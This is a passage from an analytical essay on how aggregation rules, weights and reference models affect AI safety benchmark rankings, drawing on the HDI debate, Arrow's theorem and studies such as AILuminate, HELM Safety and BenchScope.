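Rodríguez, who was head of research at the UNDP office, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to live a life they value, and doesn't put a price on lives. Extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country, so it takes thousands of dollars there to add as much as an extra year of life does. He also argued that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should give health more priority than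 before, and that the old formula didn't allow for this.

Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that unlimited compensation had been a dubious feature of the old index, but replied that the weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries, so the low value of income in rich ones couldn't be the whole explanation. He was right about the weight, because the geometric mean multiplies the health score by an income score that is close to zero in Zimbabwe. Anand cites a calculation that 50 more years of life expectancy would have raised Zimbabwe's HDI by less than 0.1.

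Ravallion preferred an index designed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies diminishing returns to each component and then adds the results. This limits how much a good score can offset a bad one, without letting a low income score reduce the value of health. But *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* reports that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. Someone building an index may therefore have to decide whether sensible trade-offs or sensible rankings matter more.

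Anand wants UNDP to return to the arithmetic mean, so that an extra year of life counts the same in every country. But Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends some complementarity, meaning that each component is worth more when the others are high. He argues that anyone would rather live an extra year with a good income and education than without them, so the year should add more to a rich country's index. He would give priority to poor countries in a second step, by giving more weight to gains for the worst off when combining the national scores into a global assessment. UNDP publishes the national scores without this step, which Fleurbaey thinks confuses readers. He also suggests asking people how they would trade longevity, education and income in their own lives.

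Fleurbaey's argument is convincing for parts of a single life, but it doesn't apply as easily to categories of harm. Failures on hate and weapons mostly hurt different people, and refusing hateful requests doesn't make it more valuable to refuse requests about weapons. Expected harm is a sum, so a score that estimates it should let good results in one category fully offset bad results in another, with categories weighted by prevalence and severity.

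Another reason to limit compensation in a safety score is that the severity weights may be too uncertain to rely on the sum. A regulator may also treat each category as a separate obligation, which favours thresholds over a geometric mean, since a geometric mean still lets strong categories offset weak ones. *A robust interpretation of criteria interactions* (Mayag, 2024) shows that the HDI formula, which is a geometric mean, is equivalent to an additive model, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

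### Weights as rates of exchange

Ravallion judged the HDI by the trade-offs between its components. In any index, the trade-off between two components is the ratio of how much the index rises for one more point on each. In a weighted mean, those rises are the weights, which according to Munda and Nardo have no meaning except as trade-offs.

Most builders instead give the largest weights to the components they consider most important, as the OECD advised in 2003. Munda and Nardo object that a rate of exchange depends on units of measurement, while importance does not. Suppose people in a country of one million would accept a loss of one percentage point of protected species in return for €100 million of GDP. If the index uses GDP per person, the same trade is one point for €100 per person. The weight on species divided by the weight on GDP must therefore fall from 100 million to 100, even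 though people care about species as much as before.

Even after normalisation, the weights must change with the choice of measure. In Munda and Nardo's example, the same gain is 0.1% of the leading country's total GDP but 0.31% of the leading country's GDP per person. Similarly, deciding that weapons matter twice as much as hate doesn't determine the weights in a safety score. The builder also has to specify whether the comparison is between percentage points, standard deviations or multiples of a reference rate.

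Munda and Nardo accept only one way to set weights for a mean. An expert compares two cases that differ on just two components and adjusts one score until the cases seem equally good. For AILuminate, the expert might decide what rise in the violation rate on hate would be as bad as a one-point rise on weapons. Eleven such comparisons would be enough to set weights for its 12 categories, because the weights must also sum to 1. Munda and Nardo admit that the method is difficult and assumes scores without uncertainty, which no benchmark can provide.

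Weights in a composite score can express importance only if the aggregation rule doesn't let good results in one component offset bad results in another. Munda and Nardo recommend rules based on the work of the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. These rules compare two candidates on one component at a time and give the better candidate that component's weight as votes. The size of the difference doesn't count, so changing a component's units has no effect.

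Munda and Nardo concede that such rules lose information about how large the differences are. This is a serious drawback for safety scores. If hate, privacy and weapons have equal weights, a model that is 0.1 points better on hate and on privacy beats a model that is 30 points better on weapons, because a disastrous result in one category counts no more against a model than a narrow defeat. Majority comparisons can also produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

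### What the minimum costs

The minimum category score does reflect a disastrous result, but it is only as reliable as the measurement of the worst category. It also tends to understate a model's safety. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 1% in each of 12 categories. With 1,000 prompts per category, chance alone makes the worst measured rate about 1.5% on average. With 100 prompts per category, it is about 2.9%. The bias grows with the number of categories, so using more categories can lower a model's grade even if its behaviour stays the same.

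If the categories differ in size, small ones determine the result too often. Suppose eleven categories have 1,000 prompts each, the twelfth has 100, and the true rate is again 1% in all of them. The small category then has the worst measured rate about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in twelve if all the categories were the same size.

In MLCommons v0.5, the reference model gave unsafe responses to about 7 of the 2,290 weapons prompts. High risk began at four times the reference rate, so about 20 more flagged responses could take a system from an average weapons result to the worst overall grade. Some of those flags could be mistakes, since nearly half of the LlamaGuard flags that annotators checked were wrong. The annotators checked too few responses to measure the error rate for each category, so their checks couldn't show whether LlamaGuard was unusually strict in one of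 them. If it was, it would also have flagged more of the reference model's responses, which would cancel some of the error.

The other drawback of this rule is that improvements outside the worst category don't change the overall grade, even though Vidgen and colleagues wanted the grades to encourage targeted safety improvements. The three systems that were high risk in all seven categories would have kept the same overall grade even if their developers had fixed the problems in six.

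A geometric mean also ignores improvements in other categories when one score is zero. In Anand's example, a country scores 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income. Raising the life expectancy score to 0.8 lifts the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. On the HELM Safety leaderboard, a geometric mean would reduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score to zero because of its dubious BBQ score of 0.00.

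Builders can limit compensation without basing the whole score on one category. For example, MLCommons could keep the pooled grade but cap it at "Fair" whenever a category is clearly "Poor", meaning that the lower end of its 95% interval is at least three times the reference rate. The invented system failed on 15 of 1,000 weapons prompts, which gives a Wilson interval from 0.91% to 2.5%. The lower end is just above 0.9%, which is three times the reference rate, so the cap would reduce the system's overall grade from "Very Good" to "Fair". With 9 weapons failures, the measured rate would be 0.9%, but the interval would start at 0.5%, so the cap would not apply.

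## Scores that depend on which other models are compared

That cap's cut-off is a multiple of the reference rate, which comes from other models' results. If those models improved, a system could lose its grade even if its own responses stayed the same.

Grading against a reference system is one of three common ways to make a model's score depend on other models. Another is to rescale each test so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 1:

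rescaled score = (score − lowest score tested) / (highest score tested − lowest score tested)

The Human Development Index uses a similar formula, but with fixed bounds, such as 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, so adding a country doesn't change the other countries' scores. The third way is to average ranks or wins. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) ranked language models on general ability by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests.

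In the invented example below, higher scores are safer. Model X scores higher than model Y on hate and fraud but lower on weapons. Models P and Q score lower than both X and Y on hate and fraud, but between X and Y on weapons.

| Model | Hate | Fraud | Weapons | Plain mean | Comparisons won | Mean of rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.940 | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
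| Y | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.937 | 7 of 9 | 0.87 |
| P | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.893 | 4 of 9 | 0.36 |
| Q | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.877 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |

If the evaluator tests only X and Y, X wins two of the three comparisons and has a rescaled mean of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for Y. Adding P and Q puts Y ahead on both measures, even though X and Y respond as before. A model's plain mean doesn't depend on other models' results, so X stays slightly ahead on that measure.

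With m models and no ties, a model's mean win rate is (m − average rank) / (m − 1), so win rates and average ranks give the same order. On any one test, the gap in rank between two models is one plus the number of models that score between them. P and Q both score between X and Y on weapons, so adding them increases Y's lead there from one place to three, while X's leads on hate and fraud stay at one place each. Adding P and Q also reverses the order under rescaling, because their low scores widen the range on hate and fraud, which shrinks X's 2-point lead from the whole range to a fifth of it.

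Developers could exploit this. If P and Q were smaller versions of Y, its developer could move Y above X just by submitting them.

HELM Safety's leaderboard uses a plain mean, but if it used win rates and counted ties as half a win, adding one model could reverse the order of two others. If only GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 had been tested, Gemini would be second with a win rate of 0.60 and Claude third with 0.57. Adding DeepSeek R1 would put Claude second with 0.68, ahead of Gemini's 0.60. R1 scores below both on three benchmarks, but on SimpleSafetyTests and BBQ it scores below Claude and one point above Gemini. One point is less than the sampling error on SimpleSafetyTests.

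### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. One of its standard conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective order of two candidates to depend only on how voters rank those two. If tests are the voters and models are the candidates, average ranks and win rates violate this condition.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that other ways of combining rankings have similar trouble. With at least three candidates and two voters, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

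- The rule produces a consistent overall ranking from any possible combination of votes.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Mean win rate meets the first three conditions, so it must fail the fourth.

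Majority voting between each pair of models meets the fourth condition but fails the first, because it can produce cycles. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in HELM's results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The voters were metrics, including accuracy, speed and output length. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two votes to one. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

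However, most individual comparisons had no cycle. Gordienko and colleagues tried many small sets of models and measures, and majority voting ranked the models consistently in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of votes, but many of these never occur when the tests measure similar things. A safety composite that includes tests of both refusal and excessive caution is probably more prone to cycles than one with refusal tests alone.

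Gordienko and colleagues also describe what to do when a cycle occurs. An evaluator can check whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the plain mean, which uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. But a plain mean only makes sense if a point on one test counts as much as a point on another.

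### What ranks gain

Ranks avoid the need for comparable scales. HELM Lite scored some tests by exact matches and others by measures such as BLEU, which rates translations, and Liang and colleagues called averaging such different measures "dubious semantically". They acknowledged that a mean win rate depends on the full set of models compared and has no meaning in isolation. Some later HELM leaderboards, including HELM Safety and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), report mean scores instead.

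Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, argued in detail for using ranks. Their ideal is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the separate tests on the fewest pairs of systems. Finding it can take too much computation, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks. In one example, they compare systems A, B and C on six tasks, with lower scores better. Scores run from 10 to 15 on one task and from 0.01 to 0.03 on another. The total score puts A first and C last, and the Borda count reverses that order. Without the task that has the largest numbers, the total would also put C first.

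Colombo and colleagues then simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order of the systems on some of the tasks. In three settings, the mean put over three quarters of all pairs of systems in the wrong order after 2, 3 and 5 tasks were reversed, respectively. Their best rank-based method made that many errors only when 10 or 11 tasks were reversed. However, scores were more spread out on the reversed tasks than on the others, which is when a mean does badly.

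Colombo and colleagues compared the mean and the Borda count on real results from three language benchmarks. The two methods agreed on the best system and gave similar rankings overall, with rank correlations from 0.82 to 0.92. The Borda ranking changed less when the researchers dropped tasks. The systems date from before ChatGPT. The main experiments varied the tasks instead of the systems, so they didn't test the main weakness of ranks, which is that they depend on which systems are compared.

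Ranks are less useful in a safety composite whose tests all report the share of safe responses. They would be more useful in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which averages overconfidence with rates of harmful behaviour. But ranks don't reflect the size of the differences between models, and neither do Munda and Nardo's majority comparisons.

### How often new models change the order

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, proposed eight voting rules for benchmarks and tested how adding new systems affects the rankings from five of them. They started with two random systems from a leaderboard, added the others one at a time in random order, and counted how often the ranking changed. The table shows averages over 50 runs on two language benchmarks, GLUE (30 systems) and SuperGLUE (22 systems).

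| Rule | How it ranks systems | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | Number of systems beaten by majority, minus number lost to | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | Size of the worst majority defeat | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | Number of first places | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | Points that fall evenly with rank | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | 9.1 | 4.2 |

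Minimax and Plurality are fairly stable partly because they leave many systems tied (21 and 25 on GLUE). Copeland is about as stable as Minimax but produces far fewer ties, so it is the best of the five for a leaderboard that must rank systems and keeps adding new ones.

Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven leaderboards that use win rates, including one for fairness and one for nudity in generated images. An algorithm then searched the remaining models for a subset that would change the order at the top as much as possible. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model moved at least half of the maximum distance. On a leaderboard with 26 models, the top fifth is five models, so half of the maximum distance is two places. Because the search looked for the worst case, it doesn't show how often an ordinary new model would change the rankings.

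Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks tended to be more sensitive to added models when their tests ranked models more differently, a property they call diversity. The correlation was 0.61 or 0.50, depending on how they measured sensitivity. A benchmark made of copies of one test would be perfectly stable, but the copies would add no information. This trade-off is a problem for safety composites because their builders combine tests to cover different harms.

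Zhang and Hardt found an even stronger relationship, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77, for seven benchmarks that average raw scores. Adding a model can't change how a plain mean ranks the existing ones, so they instead measured sensitivity by replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test, which has the same effect as reducing its weight, in some cases by a factor of 100. Few evaluators would call such a change irrelevant, so this result is weaker evidence against plain means than it looks.

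These experiments all used old models, as did a later test that Gordienko and colleagues ran in 2026. For each MMLU subject, they averaged the models' ranks on accuracy, speed and length of output. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Accuracy and efficiency often conflict, so reversals would probably be rarer in averages of tests that mostly agree.

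One stated goal of the Germanic-language leaderboard in *Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) is that a new model should change other models' scores as little as possible. Nielsen and colleagues judged that average ranks partly achieve this, because only models below the new one change rank. But this gives little protection, since P and Q changed only X's rank on weapons and still put Y ahead. Nielsen and colleagues instead measure how far each model is behind the best one, in standard deviations of the scores on that test, and ignore differences that aren't statistically significant. Their method takes the size of differences into account, but a very weak new model would still increase the standard deviation and shrink all the other gaps on that test.

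A simpler solution is to calculate every model's win rate against a fixed panel of models. The choice of panel would still affect the order, but adding a new model would not change the order of the existing ones.

### AILuminate's moving reference

AILuminate compares each system with a reference instead of with every other system. The reference rate is the higher violation rate of the two safest small open models. All grades below "Excellent" depend on the ratio of the system's violation rate to this reference rate, with cut-offs at 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The table shows how the grade of an unchanged system with a violation rate of 0.6% responds as the reference improves.

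| Reference rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 0.8% | 0.75 | Good |
| 0.3% | 2 | Fair |
| 0.15% | 4 | Poor |

Ghosh and colleagues wanted grades to reflect what the best widely available systems can achieve with current technology. They expect the reference to improve over time and intended the standard to rise with it. Using the worse of two results ensures that at least two accessible systems earn "Good" or better. This is a reasonable way to push developers to keep up, but it means a grade describes a system's safety relative to its competitors at a particular time. A buyer who sees "Good" on two reports from different years can't assume the violation rates are similar.

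The reference changes more slowly than it would if it followed the single best model. Suppose the two safest small models have rates of 0.6% and 0.8%, so the reference is 0.8%, the second-lowest rate. A new model with a rate of 0.1% would lower the reference only to 0.6%. If older models stay eligible and the test stays the same, new models can never raise the reference, so an unchanged system's grade can fall but not rise.

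Changing the comparison models can reverse the order of two systems by win rate, but not by overall grade, because MLCommons divides both systems' violation rates by the same number. The order can reverse if each category has its own reference rate and the worst category determines the grade, as in v0.5. Suppose system A has violation rates of 1.0% for hate and 0.2% for weapons, and B has 0.5% and 0.4%. With reference rates of 1.0% for hate and 0.5% for weapons, A's worst ratio is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, so B is ahead. If the weapons reference rate falls to 0.2%, A's worst ratio is still 1.0 but B's rises to 2.0, so A is ahead.

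Ghosh and colleagues fixed the cut-off for "Excellent" at 0.1%, beyond what current systems achieved, to encourage progress. If the reference rate fell to 0.2%, "Very Good" would require a rate of 0.1% or less. Any system that met this requirement would already earn "Excellent", so none would be graded "Very Good".

Very low reference rates also make the grades for single hazards unstable. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, a reference rate of 0.3% means three unsafe responses. A system with four would have a ratio of 1.33 and a grade of "Good". If the reference model had given one fewer unsafe response, the same system would have a ratio of 2 and a grade of "Fair".

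## How far rankings move when the aggregation rule changes

Sensitivity analysis measures how often reversals like these occur. The evaluator lists every choice that a reasonable person could have made differently, such as which tests to include, how to weight them, which mean to use and how to treat a missing result. A computer picks one option for each choice at random, recalculates every model's score and rank, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give each model's range of ranks and the share of runs in which it came first. A model that stays between second and fourth in 95% of runs has a fairly secure position, while the published rank of a model that moves between second and fifteenth depends largely on the evaluator's choices.

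How far rankings appear to move depends on which alternative aggregation rules are tested. Almost any ranking will look fragile if one of the alternatives puts 95% of the weight on a single test, and solid if the alternatives make only tiny changes.

### Drawing weights at random

An evaluator can't draw each weight separately, because the weights must add up to 1. Evaluators usually draw them together from a Dirichlet distribution. In its simplest form, this is like cutting a stick at random points and using the lengths of the pieces as the weights, so six tests take five cuts. Every possible set of weights is then equally likely. The pieces tend to be uneven. On average, the longest is 41% of the stick and the shortest is 3%.

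A setting called α controls how uneven the weights are. Random cuts correspond to α = 1. Higher values make the weights more equal, while values below 1 tend to give one or two tests most of the weight.

### When no weights can reverse two models

Model X dominates model Y if it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. X then ranks above Y under any positive weights, so comparing them doesn't require sampling random weights. X also stays ahead under a geometric or harmonic mean, since both rise whenever a component rises (as long as no score is zero). Foster, McGillivray and Seth built a test of composite indices on this idea. If neither model dominates, each scores higher on some component, and giving that component enough weight will put that model ahead.

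Among the six HELM Safety models whose scores appear above, one model dominates the other in only 5 of the 15 pairs. GPT-5 dominates Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4; Claude Sonnet 4.5 dominates R1; and Gemini 2.5 Pro dominates Grok-4. But dominance is a strict standard, because it must hold even under weights that nobody would propose. Claude leads Grok-4 by 52 points on HarmBench and fails to dominate it only because it scores one point lower on XSTest.

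Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest agreeing on a minimum and maximum weight for each component instead. A comparison is robust if no weights within those limits reverse it. Because a weighted mean is linear in the weights, only the most extreme sets of weights within the limits need checking. For five benchmarks with weights between 10% and 50%, those sets are the 20 ways of assigning weights of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

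| Model | Rank with equal weights | Ranks with weights of 10–50% | Ranks with any positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1–2 | 1–5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3–4 | 1–5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 3–4 | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 5 | 3–6 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 6 | 3–6 |

When each benchmark's weight is limited to between 10% and 50%, 13 of the 15 comparisons are robust. The other two are between models adjacent in the ranking. Claude overtakes GPT-5, by 0.981 to 0.979, if BBQ gets 50% of the weight and SimpleSafetyTests 20%, and Llama can overtake Gemini in a similar way. These limits are also a judgement, but people may find it easier to agree on limits than on exact weights.

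### BenchScope: 4,576 models and 10,000 weightings

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) applied random weights to the scores of 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. On this leaderboard, the company Hugging Face scored models on six capability benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), MMLU-Pro (knowledge), and BBH and MuSR (both reasoning). Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of weights and counted how often the model that leads with equal weights lost first place.

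| α | Typical distance of a weight from an equal share (16.7%) | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 points | 63% |
| 1 | 14 points | 38% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |

Twenty-three models came first at least once with α = 1. Even in the mildest setting, where most weights stay within about 5 points of an equal share, the leader changed in roughly one draw in eight. The usual leader does well overall but ranks only 441st on MATH, so it loses first place when mathematics gets much more weight.

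Sha and Zhao also tried removing MMLU-Pro. Its scores have a rank correlation of 0.96 with BBH's, so removing it loses very little information. Yet the top model fell to fourth, and 1,477 models, about a third of the total, moved by more than 100 places. One reason is that the removal also changes the weights. BBH and MMLU-Pro together made up a third of the score, but BBH alone makes up only a fifth of the new one, so what the two benchmarks both measure counts for less.

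The old and new rankings still agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.946. The large moves are compatible with this because the list is so long. If there are no ties, that tau means about 2.7% of all pairs switched order. Each model is in 4,575 pairs, so the average model switched order with about 124 others. A move of 100 places covers about 2% of this leaderboard, which would be less than half a place among 20 models. The change of leader matters more to someone choosing a model, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

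Removing more tests had a larger effect. When Sha and Zhao kept only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which they chose because they overlap little, tau fell to 0.837 and only five of the original top ten remained there. They also tried every set of four tests, and tau against the full ranking ranged from 0.764 to 0.943. They conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Their figures don't establish this, because they measure the effect of the tests on the whole order but the effect of the weights only on first place. Leaving out a test is also the same as giving it zero weight. And a close match to the published ranking doesn't show that a set of tests is well chosen, since the set of four with the highest tau contains both BBH and MMLU-Pro and so keeps the double counting that Sha and Zhao criticise.

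### Studies in which the rule mattered less

Other builders have tested their own scores and reported that the rankings changed little. In *DMind Benchmark*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 31 models on their knowledge of blockchain technology, using multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks such as checking code for security flaws. They compared their published ranking with six alternatives: a micro average over all items, a macro average over nine subject areas, each of the two question types alone, and 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures of the two types. Spearman rank correlations with the published ranking ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. At least four of the top five models stayed in the top five under every alternative, and the weakest subject areas were always the same.

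The macro average was closest to the published ranking, at 0.97, and the micro average reached 0.93. Open-ended tasks make up about a tenth of the items, so they have little effect on the micro average, and its result is almost the same as for multiple-choice questions alone (0.92).

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the type of mean instead of the weights. It tests how well 26 models handle very long inputs and combines three category scores, for basic operations, practical applications and broader assessments, with a harmonic mean. When a model's category scores are uneven, the choice of mean can change its combined score considerably. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 62, a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper prints 50.6) and a minimum of 30. But the rankings from the arithmetic and geometric means had Spearman correlations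 of at least 0.995 with the harmonic ranking, and no model moved more than three places. With the minimum, the correlation fell to 0.945 for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and one model moved seven places.

The choice of input lengths affected the rankings more than the choice among the three means. When ATLAS raised the maximum input length from 128,000 tokens to one million, 20 of the 26 models changed rank. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place, and GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth to eighth.

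Converting the results into the share of pairs that switched order makes the studies easier to compare. The ATLAS rows are for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and all the shares are calculated as if there were no ties.

| Change | Models | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switched order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard without MMLU-Pro | 4,576 | 0.946 | 2.7% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard with three tests | 4,576 | 0.837 | 8.2% |
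| DMind, macro average | 31 | 0.88 | 6% |
| DMind, micro average | 31 | 0.80 | 10% |
| DMind, open-ended tasks only | 31 | 0.78 | 11% |
| ATLAS, geometric mean | 26 | 0.988 | 0.6% |
| ATLAS, arithmetic mean | 26 | 0.975 | 1.3% |
| ATLAS, minimum | 26 | 0.809 | 10% |

Removing MMLU-Pro changed the order of a smaller share of pairs than any of DMind's six alternatives did. Yet Sha and Zhao present the MMLU-Pro result as evidence of fragility, while DMind's builders present theirs as evidence of stability. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each team emphasised. Sha and Zhao looked at first place and at how many places models moved on a very long list. DMind's builders looked at correlations and at membership of the top five, which can stay the same when first place changes.

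*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that missing results affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did. The study had four models take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. Each session's score combines whether the model finished (15%), how accurate it was (35%) and whether its responses showed patterns typical of people (50%). When all sessions were included, the models stayed in the same order under three other sets of weights, including one that counted only the human-like patterns. But many sessions ended too early to test for those patterns. The next table shows the results when the average leaves out sessions with too little data.

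| Model | Average over all sessions | Average over sessions with enough data | Sessions with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 of 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 of 100 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 of 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 of 100 |

Leaving out incomplete sessions moves Qwen from fourth place to third, because it often failed to finish but did about as well as the others when it finished. This choice also interacts with the choice of which patterns to count. With incomplete sessions left out, counting only the human-like patterns moves Qwen up again, to second. Gemini leads under all four sets of weights and both ways of averaging. Four models form only six pairs, so this is a weak test of how much weights matter in general, but Qwen's rise is a good reason to include the handling of missing data on the list of aggregation choices.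 Missing data also affects safety scores. For example, the Future of Life Institute's table treats BBQ results of 0.00 and 0.14 differently.

### What makes a ranking fragile

For a single pair of models, a short formula shows when random weights are likely to reverse the order. Suppose model X leads model Y by d_c on component c, and there are k components. Under Dirichlet weights, X's average lead in the composite is the plain mean of the d_c, and the lead varies from draw to draw with:

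standard deviation = σ_d / √(kα + 1)

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the k separate leads. X's higher rank is safe if its average lead is several times larger than the result. A reversal is therefore more likely when X's average lead is small or when its lead varies a lot from one test to another.

GPT-5's leads over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the five HELM Safety benchmarks are 6, 0, −2, 1 and 1 points, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.6. With α = 1, the lead in the composite has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, nearly as large as the mean lead. With α = 10, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points, and the ranking is very unlikely to reverse.

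Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, also prove a link between the share of robust comparisons and the association between components. Yet the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests are highly correlated, and its leader still changed often. Sha and Zhao measure the overlap between tests with what they call effective dimensionality:

ED = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The λ_i are the variances of the principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the test scores. ED is 1 if a single component explains all the differences between models, and 6 if six components explain equal shares. It is 1.7 for the whole leaderboard, but when Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and recalculated ED for groups of 500, it was 1.40 for fairly strong models and 2.52 for the very strongest. The tests therefore agree less among the top models than among those just below them. A long list also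 has more models that could overtake the leader.

The Human Development Index (HDI) ranking is also less robust at the top than overall. According to Seth and McGillivray's review of earlier studies, nearly 70% of comparisons between countries in data from 1998 to 2004 held under any weights, and over 90% held when each of the three weights stayed between 1/4 and 1/2. Among the top ten countries in the 2014 report, only 7 of 45 comparisons were fully robust. Another study in the review changed the normalisation and aggregation method as well as the weights, and found that nearly 75% of comparisons in the 2002 index could be reversed. These studies used different years and methods, but they suggest that testing only the weights can make an index look more stable than it is.

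Most of this evidence on AI models comes from tests of capability, and CogArena measures something else, so none of it directly shows how stable safety rankings are. In a similar calculation for the six HELM Safety models, with α = 1, GPT-5 would lose first place in about 14% of weightings, mostly to Claude, compared with 38% for the leader in BenchScope. This difference is weak evidence about safety tests themselves, because each of the six models comes from a different developer, and a table with several versions of each would have closer scores at the top.

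Safety composites could be less stable because some safety tests conflict with each other. Sha and Zhao prove that, if two standardised tests have a correlation of ρ, no composite of them with positive weights can correlate above √((1 + ρ) / 2) with both. For OR-Bench-Hard and either of the two refusal tests it conflicts with (correlations of −0.77 to −0.67), the ceiling would be 0.34 to 0.41. The ranking would then depend heavily on how the builder weighs excessive caution against harmful compliance. Reweighting refusal tests that mostly agree would change the ranking much less.

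### Changes over time

The aggregation rule can also affect whether a composite shows progress over time. Seth and McGillivray tested whether changes in the HDI between 1980 and 2013 depended on the weights. They allowed weights of 10% to 70% each for health and education, and 5% to 90% for income. With the arithmetic mean, the index rose in 111 of 123 countries from 1980 to 1985, and 78 of those rises held across all the allowed weights. From 2000 to 2013 it rose in all 123 countries, and 115 of those rises held.

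Seth and McGillivray call it striking that only 33 of the 123 countries had robust rises in all six periods they studied, or 36 with the geometric mean. But the standard is demanding, because a country fails if its income fell in just one period and some permitted weights make that fall outweigh its other gains. With the arithmetic mean, 106 countries had robust rises in at least four periods. The limits on the weights are also wide. They allow income to have 80% of the weight in an index of human development, which few people would choose.

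These calculations apply one rule to every year. If the builder changes the rule between editions, a country can move without any change in its policies. This happened to Chile in the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In early 2018 Paul Romer, then the bank's chief economist, told a newspaper that he no longer trusted the way the bank produced the index, and apologised to Chile. In a piece also titled *Doing Business*, he recalculated Chile's rank using only the variables available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. On that basis Chile fell 5 places between the 2013 and 2017 data, compared with 21 in the published rankings.

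*Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, by Sandefur and Wadhwa, made a similar comparison for 2006 to 2018, keeping the method and the set of countries constant. It found that Chile's published rank fell under its socialist president and rose under her conservative successor, mostly because of changes in method. Sandefur and Wadhwa doubted that anyone had planned this, and found much smaller gaps for most other countries. Romer himself soon said he had seen no sign of manipulation. An external audit, *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018), checked three editions for Chile and twelve other economies and found none either. Each major change of method had a sound economic reason, but together the changes moved many countries' scores "mechanically", without any real change in the ease of doing business.

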